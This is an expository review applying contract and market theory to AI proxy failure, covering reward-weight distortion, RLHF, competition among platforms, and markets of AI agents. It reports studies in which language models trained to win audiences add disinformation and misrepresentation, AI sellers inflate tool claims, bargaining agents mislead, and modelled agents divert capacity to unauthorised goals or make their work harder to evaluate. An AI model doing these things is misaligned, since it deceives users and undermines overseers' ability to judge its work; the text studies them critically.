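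An equilibrium usually means that nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Here only the agent makes a choice, and the evaluation stays fixed. If the designer could also choose the reward weights, it would do best to set them all close to zero, as with the fixed wage, because the agent's remaining weights would then be in the correct proportions. This works in the model because the agent always uses its full resources and already cares somewhat about the real goal. A developer can't rely on that, since an AI model comes to pursue the developer's goals through training on some measure.

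Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight on each quality divided by the principal's. They suggest computing it before release, since developers can inspect a reward model in ways that employers can't inspect a human incentive scheme. If raters reward pleasing answers too much relative to accurate ones, the index predicts sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support. Wang and Huang claim that an index above 1 means too much effort, but this is not always true. Suppose three qualities are equally important and λ = 0.5, and the evaluation gives the first twice its true weight, the second five times and the third none. Under the same square-root rule, the first quality has an index of 1.5 but gets only about 20% of the effort, rather than the 33% it should get, because the second attracts even more. A designer therefore has to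 compare the indices with one another. The index also can't reveal distortion in a quality that nobody thought to list.

A second result concerns AI agents that use software tools. Each pair of tools may interact in ways that need checking, and while 10 tools make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that it covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang infer that reward hacking must get worse without limit, but they haven't proved that the loss always rises as this share falls. Many of the new interactions may hardly matter, and one test of the finished work can catch faults in several at once. Wang and Huang suggest checking their prediction by giving the same model more tools and seeing whether quality drops on things that the evaluation leaves out.

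They also make two conjectures, which they say they have not proved. A sufficiently capable agent might put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Over some range of capability, a more capable agent could then leave the principal worse off.

### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model plays much the same role as the cost of effort does for an employee. For small changes, the usual penalty grows roughly with the square of the change, as |a|²/2 does. If β is the size of the penalty, 1/β acts as the incentive strength s. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/β the reward strength.

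But an employee's effort is a real cost, whereas a model's drift is not in itself a cost to anyone. When the principal in the earlier example set s = 3, it got work worth 3 for effort that cost the employee 4.5. With an AI model, users would receive the 3 and nobody would bear that cost. Stronger optimisation leaves users worse off only if it pushes the model towards something harmful, or uses up something that the neglected qualities need, such as room in a short answer. A model also doesn't need compensation for uncertain pay, so risk is no reason to weaken its incentives, although distortion still is.

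Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives depends on the effort employees make without being paid extra for it, which is usually useful, but an AI developer may want to change a model's starting habits. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model starts out giving a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values, with a reward strength of 1, raises the neutral answer's share to only 23% and the user's average value to 1.23. If the developer instead exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the average to 1.69.

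They prove that when rewards must lie between zero and a fixed maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to answers above a certain quality and zero to answers below it. The cap limits how far the model can drift, and so how much it can exploit errors in the reward. The proof assumes that the developer knows the user's values accurately. If the measure were misleading, exaggeration would also strengthen its errors.

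Standard contract theory also assumes that the agent knows what its actions will lead to. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) drops this assumption. In its simulations of small random problems, the principal had to promise a mistaken agent higher payments to get the behaviour it wanted. But the agent overestimated what it would earn, and the principal ended up better off because it paid less than the agent expected. To design such contracts, the principal has to work out what the agent believes as well as what it wants. Human employees can be mistaken too, but an employer can usually ask them what they expect to happen and get a usable answer.

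Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield place most weight on another difference, which is that human contracts come with unwritten terms. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human mover with the same contract will walk around it, because the mover knows roughly what terms courts, employers and ordinary manners add to the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need a similar source of norms outside the reward.

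They don't think developers can supply one by writing the norms down, because a complete list would be as impossible to write as a complete contract. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, and unacceptable again if the patients consider the vase sacred. Today's language models have learned a great deal about such norms from human writing, and most could explain why the mover should avoid the vase. But a model that knows a norm may still break it when its training rewards something else. A human mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it or lose the job, whereas a model faces a comparable consequence only if its developers notice the damage and change its training.

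## How can competition make proxy failure worse?

An employer that knows its performance measure is incomplete can protect unmeasured work by keeping bonuses tied to it small, but this is harder when rivals are bidding for the same staff. Competition can also spread bad practices that nobody planned, push creators towards clickbait, and lead different AI providers to make the same mistakes. Each of these effects occurs only under particular conditions.

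### Bidding for talent

In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2015) study a job with two parts. The employer can measure individual output, such as sales or short-term revenue, but not teamwork, long-term investment or care with risk. Workers do some unmeasured work anyway, out of pride or loyalty, but effort on either part makes effort on the other more tiring. More talented workers produce more measured output. Workers know how talented they are, but employers don't.

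Each worker gets a fixed salary z and a bonus y for each unit of measured output. With talent θ, the worker chooses unmeasured effort a and measured effort b to maximise

va + y(θ + b) + z − C(a, b),

where v is the satisfaction from a unit of unmeasured work and C is the cost of effort.

In an invented example, suppose a unit of unmeasured effort and a unit of measured output are each worth 4 to the firm. Let v be 2 and the cost of effort a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. Talented workers produce two-thirds of a unit more than the rest. The most efficient bonus is then 2, and workers put 1.33 units of effort into each part of the job.

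If every firm paid this bonus, a firm would keep 2 from each unit of output, so a talented worker would bring in 1.33 more profit than an ordinary one. Rival firms would compete that profit away by offering talented workers a higher salary, but ordinary workers would claim to be talented and take the same offer. Firms therefore shift pay from the salary to the bonus until the offer appeals only to people who expect to produce a lot. In the example, the bonus for talented workers has to rise to 3. They double their measured effort to 2.67 and halve their unmeasured effort to 0.67. The total surplus, which counts the workers' satisfaction and the cost of their effort, falls by 0.67 per talented worker.

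A single employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake. It gives talented workers the efficient bonus but gives ordinary workers a bonus that is too small, because a larger one would force it to pay talented workers more. If a fifth of the workers are talented, the ordinary bonus is 1.875 instead of 2. The average loss per worker is about 0.008, compared with 0.133 under perfect competition.

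To study the cases in between, Bénabou and Tirole place workers along a line between two firms and vary the cost of travelling to either one. As this cost falls, the firms compete harder, and the bonus for ordinary workers rises to the efficient level. After that, the bonus for talented workers rises above that level. Welfare is therefore "hill-shaped", rising with competition to the best possible level and then falling. Profits fall throughout, and talented workers gain more than ordinary ones.

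The result depends on both the unmeasured work and the hidden talent. If measured output were all that mattered, perfect competition would be efficient. The loss grows with the value of the unmeasured work and with the gap in talent. It is larger if neglecting that work also harms outsiders, such as taxpayers who have to rescue a bank.

Bénabou and Tirole cite figures that fit this account. The share of American jobs with explicit performance pay rose from 38% in the 1970s to 45% in the 1990s. Major investment banks were losing staff to hedge funds, and the share of their revenue that came from trading with their own money rose from under 20% in 1998 to 45% in 2006. Technology and regulation were also changing, so neither figure isolates the effect of competition for staff.

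In the simplest version of the model, a regulator can restore efficiency by capping bonuses at the efficient level. But a cap can make things worse if firms respond with other rewards that cost more than they are worth to staff, as letting them take outside consulting work might. A small tax on total pay always helps in this model, because it reduces what ordinary workers could gain by passing themselves off as talented, so firms can tell the two groups apart with less extreme bonuses.

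### Selection without intent

Firms in the bonus model choose their contracts deliberately, but *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) describes how a proxy can also reshape a whole profession through selection. In the paper's simulation, people compete on a proxy, as scientists do on publications. Each person has a way of working, learned from a laboratory or company, that favours either the proxy or the goal. In every round, people see how they rank and adjust their effort. Some of the losers then leave the profession and are replaced by newcomers, who copy the winners' way of working with small variations.

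A simpler, invented example shows how selection can reduce the number of reliable papers even if no laboratory changes its methods or tries to game the measure. Of 100 laboratories, 50 are careful and each publish one paper a year, 90% of which hold up. The other 50 are hasty and each publish two, 30% of which hold up. Each year the ten laboratories with the fewest papers close, and ten copies of the most productive ones open. After five years every laboratory is hasty. The yearly number of papers has risen from 150 to 200, but the number that hold up has fallen from 75 to 60.

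Whether selection does this much damage depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal. Braganza represents this by the angle between them, like the angle between value and measure in the contract model. The cosine of the angle is how much work aimed entirely at the proxy advances the goal, compared with work aimed directly at the goal. At 60 degrees, it achieves half as much. At 90 degrees it achieves nothing, and at larger angles it does harm.

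The simulated people also care about doing their jobs well, which limits the drift towards the proxy. The system settles at a level of corruption that depends on the strength of this motive and on how informative the proxy is. Competition mainly affects the pressure towards that level. Some competition also helps, because people work hardest when it is moderate. Braganza thinks such a process could explain why bad practices persist in fields where almost everybody complains about them, since someone who abandons them alone risks dropping out of the profession.

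In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues, including Braganza, extend the argument to brains and ecosystems as well as economies. They claim that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They call this "proxy failure" but accept that it is often only partial.

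The claim is broad partly because it doesn't specify how large the effect is. In the "benign" case described earlier, the correlation weakens but the goal still improves. The pressure could therefore exist everywhere but matter only in some places. It is also debatable whether a brain circuit, a peacock and a university department share one mechanism or only a similar pattern. A department, unlike a peacock, can notice that its measure is failing and replace it.

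Braganza's evidence has similar limits. He argues that rich economies have become mostly proxy-oriented, partly because well-being rises only with the logarithm of income. This shows only diminishing returns, because a logarithm never stops rising. To show failure, the argument also requires that environmental damage grows in proportion to income and may eventually outweigh the gains. He acknowledges that much of the evidence for corrupted practices comes from interviews, editorials and surveys, and that any single study is hard to interpret. His model also assumes that society agrees on a goal and that people know how their own work serves it.

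### Creators competing for recommendations

In the model of moreish content described earlier, the platform chose from content that already existed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, ask what creators will make when a platform promotes whatever gets the most engagement. Each creator chooses a level of quality q and an amount of clickbait g. In their main example,

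engagement = q + g

user's utility = α + q − g/t

creator's cost = q + γg.

Here α is the value to the user of a post that took no effort, t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, and γ < 1 is the effort clickbait takes relative to quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging post among those that leave the user no worse off than doing something else. Each recommendation is worth 1 to the creator.

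Clickbait raises engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add as much as users will tolerate. Users tolerate more clickbait only in better posts, so the posts with the most clickbait also tend to have the highest quality.

The table below works out the example for two creators and identical users, with α and t both equal to 1.

| What the platform promotes | Average quality users see | Average user utility |
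|---|---|---|
| Engagement, when clickbait is free | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, when clickbait costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Posts at random | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When the platform promotes engagement, the creator who spends more wins. Each creator varies its spending unpredictably between 0 and 1, because a rival could narrowly beat any fixed amount, and the winner spends two-thirds on average. If clickbait is free, creators spend everything on quality. If clickbait costs half as much as quality, each creator spends the first 0.5 entirely on clickbait, along with a third of anything above that. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical, the average quality people consume falls as clickbait becomes more expensive, provided that effortless posts aren't too unpleasant.

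They infer that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't always make users better off, as the last column of the table shows. When clickbait takes creators no effort, users get higher quality but lower utility, because creators add clickbait until it cancels out the whole benefit. On these numbers, a platform that cared about its users' welfare would prefer clickbait to take effort.

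Recommending posts at random serves users better here than recommending by engagement, because creators have no reason to make any effort and users get plain posts worth 1 each. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random choice is better for users whenever they are identical and effortless posts have some value. If effortless posts have no value, users get zero under both methods. When users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, either method can be better. In a version of the model based on watch time, recommending by engagement can be better when there are two kinds of user with fairly similar tolerances.

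Promoting engagement can reduce engagement. If there are many kinds of user with widely spaced tolerances, each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Promoting quality instead makes creators compete for all users at once, and total engagement can be higher as a result. This can't happen when users are identical. Platforms can't observe quality directly, so they could promote it only imperfectly, perhaps by relying on user surveys.

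Immorlica and colleagues checked one prediction against a survey of 1,730 people about tweets in their Twitter feeds. They measured gaming by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of likes. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was practically zero.

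These correlations are weak, and likes are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. Angry tweets might get more likes just because people enjoy them. The data also show only whether clickbait and quality appear together, not whether users would be better off with random recommendations.

### When better predictions serve users worse

Competition can also weaken the link between a measure and welfare even when nobody uses tricks. Developers usually judge a prediction system by the error rate it would have if everybody used it. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows that lowering this error rate can hurt users who choose between several providers.

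In their example, three providers compete for users, 60% of whom need the answer "yes" and 40% "no". The providers cannot tell the users apart. A single provider would do best to say "yes" to everyone and be wrong 40% of the time. But if all three did this, each would get a third of the market, and any of them could gain by switching to "no" and winning the 40% who need that answer. In equilibrium, two providers say "yes" and one says "no". Every user can find a provider that gives the right answer, so the users' error rate is zero.

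Now suppose better data let the providers divide users into two equal groups. In one group 40% need "yes", and in the other 80% do. A single provider would now be wrong only 30% of the time. Competing providers still give different answers to the first group, so everyone in it can be served correctly. In the second group, a provider that answered "no" would win only 20% of users, less than the third it gets by agreeing with its rivals. All three therefore answer "yes", and the 20% who need "no" can't get it from any provider. The error rate across all users rises from 0 to 10%.

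With m equally well-known providers and two possible answers, at least one provider serves the minority in a group only if that minority makes up more than 1/m of the group, so a market with more providers serves smaller minorities. Better information does the most damage when it pushes a minority just below this threshold. Further improvements in information then help, because the minority without a provider keeps shrinking.

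In this example, users have an error rate of 0.1 with three providers, compared with 0.3 if they all had to use the best single provider, so competition itself doesn't harm them. The harm comes from the better data, which a developer looking only at single-provider accuracy would have expected to help.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations where three to eight providers classified 50,000 small photographs using image features from one of five existing neural networks. When there were ten categories, users did better with features from the network ResNet18 than with those from VGG16 at every number of providers tested, although a single provider would have made substantially more errors with ResNet18. When there were two categories, the better network for users sometimes depended on the number of providers.

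These results depend on users being able to tell, at least roughly, which provider is right for them. This is plausible for music recommendations, where people can listen and switch, but less so for medical advice, where a patient may find out much later, or never, that an answer was wrong. In the model, every provider also has the same underlying data, and there are no prices or investment in new data. The model may fit companies that adapt the same pretrained AI model for different uses, but the experiments cover only classification, not systems that write text.

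### Training AI models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

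For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning behind it. The second method, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on new items.

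With text feedback, the trained Llama model won 55.9% of its contests against the original in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. The figures for Qwen were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. A further model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content, with these results:

| Share of messages, before and after text feedback | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
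| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78.

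The paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. For the Llama model with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms, less than the variation between repeated checks. The election figures also combine different runs. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run, but the disinformation rate started at only 1.7%.

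Deception also can't explain most of the gain in sales. With text feedback, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points, while its win rate rose by about 6 points. Even if each extra false claim had turned a loss into a win, the false claims that the checks detected would account for less than a tenth of the improvement. This suggests that a developer could filter out the false claims and keep most of the benefit.

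El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The gains in win rates were similar or larger on average. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by averages of 18% and 19% respectively. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The amount of dishonesty the training produces therefore depends heavily on the audience.

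### What a simulated audience leaves out

A simulated shopper picks one of two messages. It can't return a disappointing product, warn other buyers or remember the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the effect. An AI audience may also prefer messages written in a style like its own.

The researchers also tested one trained model on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the model became more persuasive to humans. But participants didn't have to buy or use the products, so we can't tell from this test whether the advantage would last once people had tried them.

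The experiment also involves less competition than the paper's title suggests. During training, each model's drafts compete only with each other, and no rival adapts in response. The results are therefore evidence about optimising for an audience's choices. Competition may encourage this, but a company with no competitors could run the same training to sell more.

### Tests with rival AI sellers

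Later experiments used a different design from El and Zou's, with AI agents as both sellers and buyers. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, with ten tools competing on each platform. An AI seller wrote each tool's description and could revise it every round after seeing its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The researchers instructed sellers only to get chosen more often, without mentioning honesty. Buyers had to choose a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which claims were true and which choices would succeed.

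With each of the five models tested as sellers, the descriptions claimed more and more features, some of which the tools usually failed to deliver. In seven of the ten combinations of model and platform, the most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share. With four of the models, buyers still succeeded about as often as before because they chose other capable tools instead. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and tended to pick whichever came first in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

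This is closer to a race between rivals, since each seller could respond to the others and no training was involved. All the sellers had the same incentive and instructions, but by the last round Gemini 3.8 Flash made 4.7 claims per Amazon description that its own evidence contradicted, while no other model averaged more than 0.8. Competition gave sellers a reason to make such claims, but how many they made depended on the model. The researchers deliberately withheld prices, sellers' names and usage figures from buyers, so bad sellers didn't risk losing business through a bad reputation.

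In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over goods such as rice and soap. Without extra training, agents that knew the other side's limit tended to mislead about their own, yet they got worse deals than agents without that knowledge. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, which made it bargain better but less honestly. Training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced total welfare. The buyer always valued the goods more than the seller did, so the lost welfare came from deals the two sides failed to make.

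*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes this loss of honesty as a recurring finding in research on AI market agents whose profits conflict with telling the truth. Market rules can counteract it. In a simulated online shop, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that combining seller reputations with a warranty scheme nearly eliminated deception, even when sellers faced higher platform fees or financial distress. But in a price war, honest selling lost much of its cost advantage as margins shrank, and deception returned to about the level seen with reputations alone.

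## When do competition and prices bring the proxy back toward the goal?

The usual argument for markets is that a supplier who serves customers badly loses them. A restaurant can attract diners with good photographs, but people who disliked the meal go elsewhere next time. Repeat visits are a better guide to what diners want than first bookings, because returning diners have already eaten the food. In the simulated shop described earlier, seller reputations and a warranty scheme gave buyers similar protection and removed nearly all deception.

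Careful buyers can sometimes protect themselves even against things a seller hides. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) sets out the reasoning before examining where it fails. If publishing a price costs nothing, a rational buyer assumes that a hidden price is high. Suppose equal numbers of hotels charge extra fees of $0, $10, $20 and $30. Guests who see no list of fees expect to pay the average of $15, so hotels that charge $0 or $10 gain by publishing. Guests then expect to pay $25 at the others, so the $20 hotels gain by publishing too. Only the $30 hotels still hide their fees, and guests can work out what they charge.

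In both cases, some sellers gain by serving buyers well. Competition might also help when every supplier tries to steer the buyer toward something other than what the buyer wants, as long as they don't all steer in the same direction.

### Advisers with different biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who asks AI systems for advice on which action to take. The best action depends on facts y that the user doesn't know, such as what is wrong with a patient. The user's utility from action a is u(a, y), on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the k providers has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on the user's action. Providers decide in advance how their systems will respond in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model before releasing it. The user knows how each system behaves and makes the best use of it.

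No provider has to share the user's aims. The condition, which the researchers call market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights w can't be negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error.

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the doctor is choosing between two drugs, worth 0.6 and 0.5 to a particular patient (the numbers are invented). Each company's system scores the drugs by their worth to the patient, but adds 0.2 if the doctor prescribes the company's own drug. The first company's system scores the two drugs at 0.8 and 0.5, and the second company's system scores them at 0.6 and 0.7. If the doctor could consult only the second system, it would steer the doctor to the worse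 drug. But the two systems' average scores for the drugs are 0.7 and 0.6, exactly 0.1 above the doctor's own values, so the condition holds with no error.

A bias that all providers share doesn't cancel out. If each system instead added 0.2 for prescribing any drug, every weighted average would contain the same bias. The best choice of c would divide the error equally between prescribing a drug and prescribing none, leaving ε at 0.1.

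### Why rivalry can help the user

Suppose the providers are in equilibrium, and let U* be the most the user could get from a single, perfectly aligned provider. If one of the actual providers switched to giving that provider's answers, the user would get at least U*. No provider gains by switching, or this would not be an equilibrium. The weighted average of their utilities therefore doesn't rise either. Since that average always stays within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, the user can't be missing out on much:

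user's utility in equilibrium ≥ U* − 2ε.

With the two rival drug companies, ε is zero and the doctor does as well as with an unbiased adviser. When both systems are biased towards prescribing, the doctor could lose up to 0.2, because each system would gain by recommending no drug only if that helped the patient by more than 0.2.

The proof requires that the user get the same result whichever provider switches. Collina and colleagues give three cases where this is true or nearly true.

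If the user consults every provider, competition brings the proxy back toward the goal as long as a perfectly aligned provider could always teach the user the best action. The user would then take that action no matter who explained it.

A user can manage with less exact information by reporting their current beliefs honestly throughout each conversation and then choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × estimated utility), the formula used earlier for human error. The randomness lowers expected utility by at most log(number of actions)/λ, or about 0.12 with ten actions and λ = 20. A higher λ reduces this loss but makes choices more sensitive to errors in the estimates. The result also assumes that what the user knows and what the providers know overlap, so that learning one makes the other less useful. The proof's general bound on conversation length is very loose. With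 ten actions and a 1% chance of failure, it guarantees estimates within 0.1 of the truth only after about 3 quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they would.

In the simplest case, a user tests all the providers and then deals only with the best one, as an employer might after a trial period. The loss is again at most 2ε, without assuming anything about how much a perfectly aligned provider could teach.

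It also matters whether providers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets a utility of 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one, and the two lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict without evidence anyway. The defence lawyer reports innocence for every innocent client and for half of the guilty ones, which makes those reports just credible enough to win an acquittal. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone. When the lawyers take each other into account, the judge learns the truth in every equilibrium and gets 2. A user who collects opinions from several biased systems may therefore gain little unless the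 systems' makers are competing to influence the decision.

### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AI systems can match a user better than any one system. In 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, GPT-4.1 mini played the user, with instructions to judge as an ordinary person would. The same model, given 100 rephrasings of those instructions, served as the providers. The best weighted average of the providers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider. A second test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with average human ratings as the user's utility. There the reduction was about 71%, which means the typical error shrank by a little under half. A plain average did worse than the best single provider on MovieLens, so the weights matter, but the theorem holds even if nobody in the market knows them.

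The third test compared individual people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. A combination of the models with non-negative weights consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that different errors can offset one another, but they don't establish that ε is small. The theorem depends on the largest error over all actions and circumstances, which can be large even when the average error is low. In the ETHICS test, the researchers used one model for both the user and the providers. They got similar results with more varied instructions, including those for a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst, but the simulated providers were still not rival companies.

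Separate simulations covered small markets with up to six providers, in which the user picked the single best one. Even in the worst equilibrium for the user, the user did at least as well as the theoretical bound, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain.

The condition could also hold because many developers try to serve the user and fail in different ways. If each model's utility equals the user's on average and the errors are independent, a plain average of enough models will be close to the user's utility. With ten actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 models are enough for a 95% chance that the average is within 0.1 of the user's utility for every combination of action and state. But independence is a strong assumption. Developers who train on similar text and similar ratings will probably make some of the same mistakes, and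 adding more of their models won't average those out.

### Different users and personalised answers

A single utility function can't represent users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same system, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

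The weaker condition applies the earlier one to each user separately. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user. With personalisation, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that has only the information all providers share.

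Without personalisation, the same condition isn't enough. In an example adapted from their proof, two providers know a number between 1 and 100 and two users don't. Each user gets 1 for naming the number, 0.05 for declining to guess and nothing for a wrong answer. The first provider gains 1/3 if the first user is right and 2/3 if the second user declines to guess. The second provider has the same preferences with the users reversed.

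If each provider must tell all users the same thing, both providers can settle on saying nothing. Both users then decline to guess and get 0.05, and each provider gets 2/3. A provider that revealed the number would get only 1/3, because both users would use it.

With personalisation, the first provider can tell the number to the first user only, and the second provider can tell it to the second user only. Each has a reason to do so whatever the other does, so both users learn the number and get 1. Each provider gets 1/3, half of what it got from saying nothing. Collina and colleagues compare this with a classic result in economics, in which competing firms that can set a separate price for each customer drive one another's prices down to cost. The benefit depends on competition, as earlier research they cite shows that a single provider can use private messages to exploit each person.

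A stronger condition can protect users even when everyone gets the same system. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights. If providers can also reveal everything they know, each user again does nearly as well as with an aligned provider. But the arrival of a new user can remove this protection. In one example, a single provider informs its only user, whose utility is 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, so it stops informing both, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantees when new users arrive.

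The experiment again used the opinion surveys, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. Some groups were harder to match than others.

### What the user has to be able to judge

Both papers assume that users choose what is really best for them. Users must know how useful each provider's advice is on average and how far to trust a given answer, though they don't have to know the right action in advance. An employer could come close to meeting this assumption by testing several assistants on old cases with known outcomes, but someone who tries each assistant for ten minutes and keeps the most agreeable one would not.

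The mathematics doesn't require u to be the user's welfare. It can be anything the user tries to maximise when choosing a provider and acting on its advice. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example judges drugs by how patients feel the next day, and two drugs have these invented values:

| | Relief the next day | Health after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the providers' utilities average out to next-day relief, competition leads the doctor to drug A. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee now applies to the proxy. This version of the condition would be easier to meet if companies earned more when users were immediately pleased. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on whether people choose AI assistants by momentary approval, which is an empirical question.

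The theory also differs from most real markets because its providers care about the user's decision even if the user consults someone else, as a drug company does. A company that mainly wants subscriptions cares about being chosen, and competition for market share can leave a minority without a correct answer, as in the three-provider example in the previous section.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised. Equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings, so real companies may not reach one. They also assume that the user interprets everything correctly and that providers commit to a fixed system. The second assumption becomes less realistic as AI systems remember past sessions and change over time.

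### When prices restrain an AI agent

Prices can also restrain the pursuit of a proxy even when no one switches supplier. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The proxy is the agent's own score on some unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software the firm needs. This score doesn't measure what consumers prefer, so the results don't carry over directly to clicks or ratings.

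An agent has capacity A and divides it into a units of useful work and b units diverted to the proxy. It maximises

m × Π(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where Π(a) is the firm's profit and m is the share of profits that people can expect to keep after possible accidents. The weight ψ is how much the agent values the proxy, and b₀ controls how quickly the reward from further diversion tails off. An agent that diverts some capacity stops where

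m × Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score.

If all agents divert more, firms have less useful computing to combine with workers, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ everyone again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, which raises the left side of the equation and makes diversion less attractive.

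In Pinter's main numerical example, halving useful computing would raise its marginal value by about 59% at a fixed wage, because it becomes scarcer. The wage also falls by about 13%, which brings the increase to 74%. The fall in the wage therefore strengthens a restraint that diminishing returns already provide. This restraint works only because the agent cares about profit, and an agent that cared only about the proxy score would ignore the change in marginal value.

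Misaligned preferences don't always lead to misaligned behaviour in this model. In the example, diverting nothing is an equilibrium whenever ψ is at most 0.020, because diverting the first unit would cost the agent more in profit than it would gain in score.

### How shared risk weakens the restraint

Diversion at one firm can harm others, for example when an AI agent breaks into an outside system. Pinter assumes that total diversion X raises the probability of a loss that affects the whole economy:

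q = 1 − e^(−ξX).

If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. The loss doesn't reduce the agent's proxy score, so as diversion spreads, expected profits shrink relative to the proxy, and each agent has a reason to divert more. This feedback disappears if the loss reduces the proxy score by the same proportion as profits.

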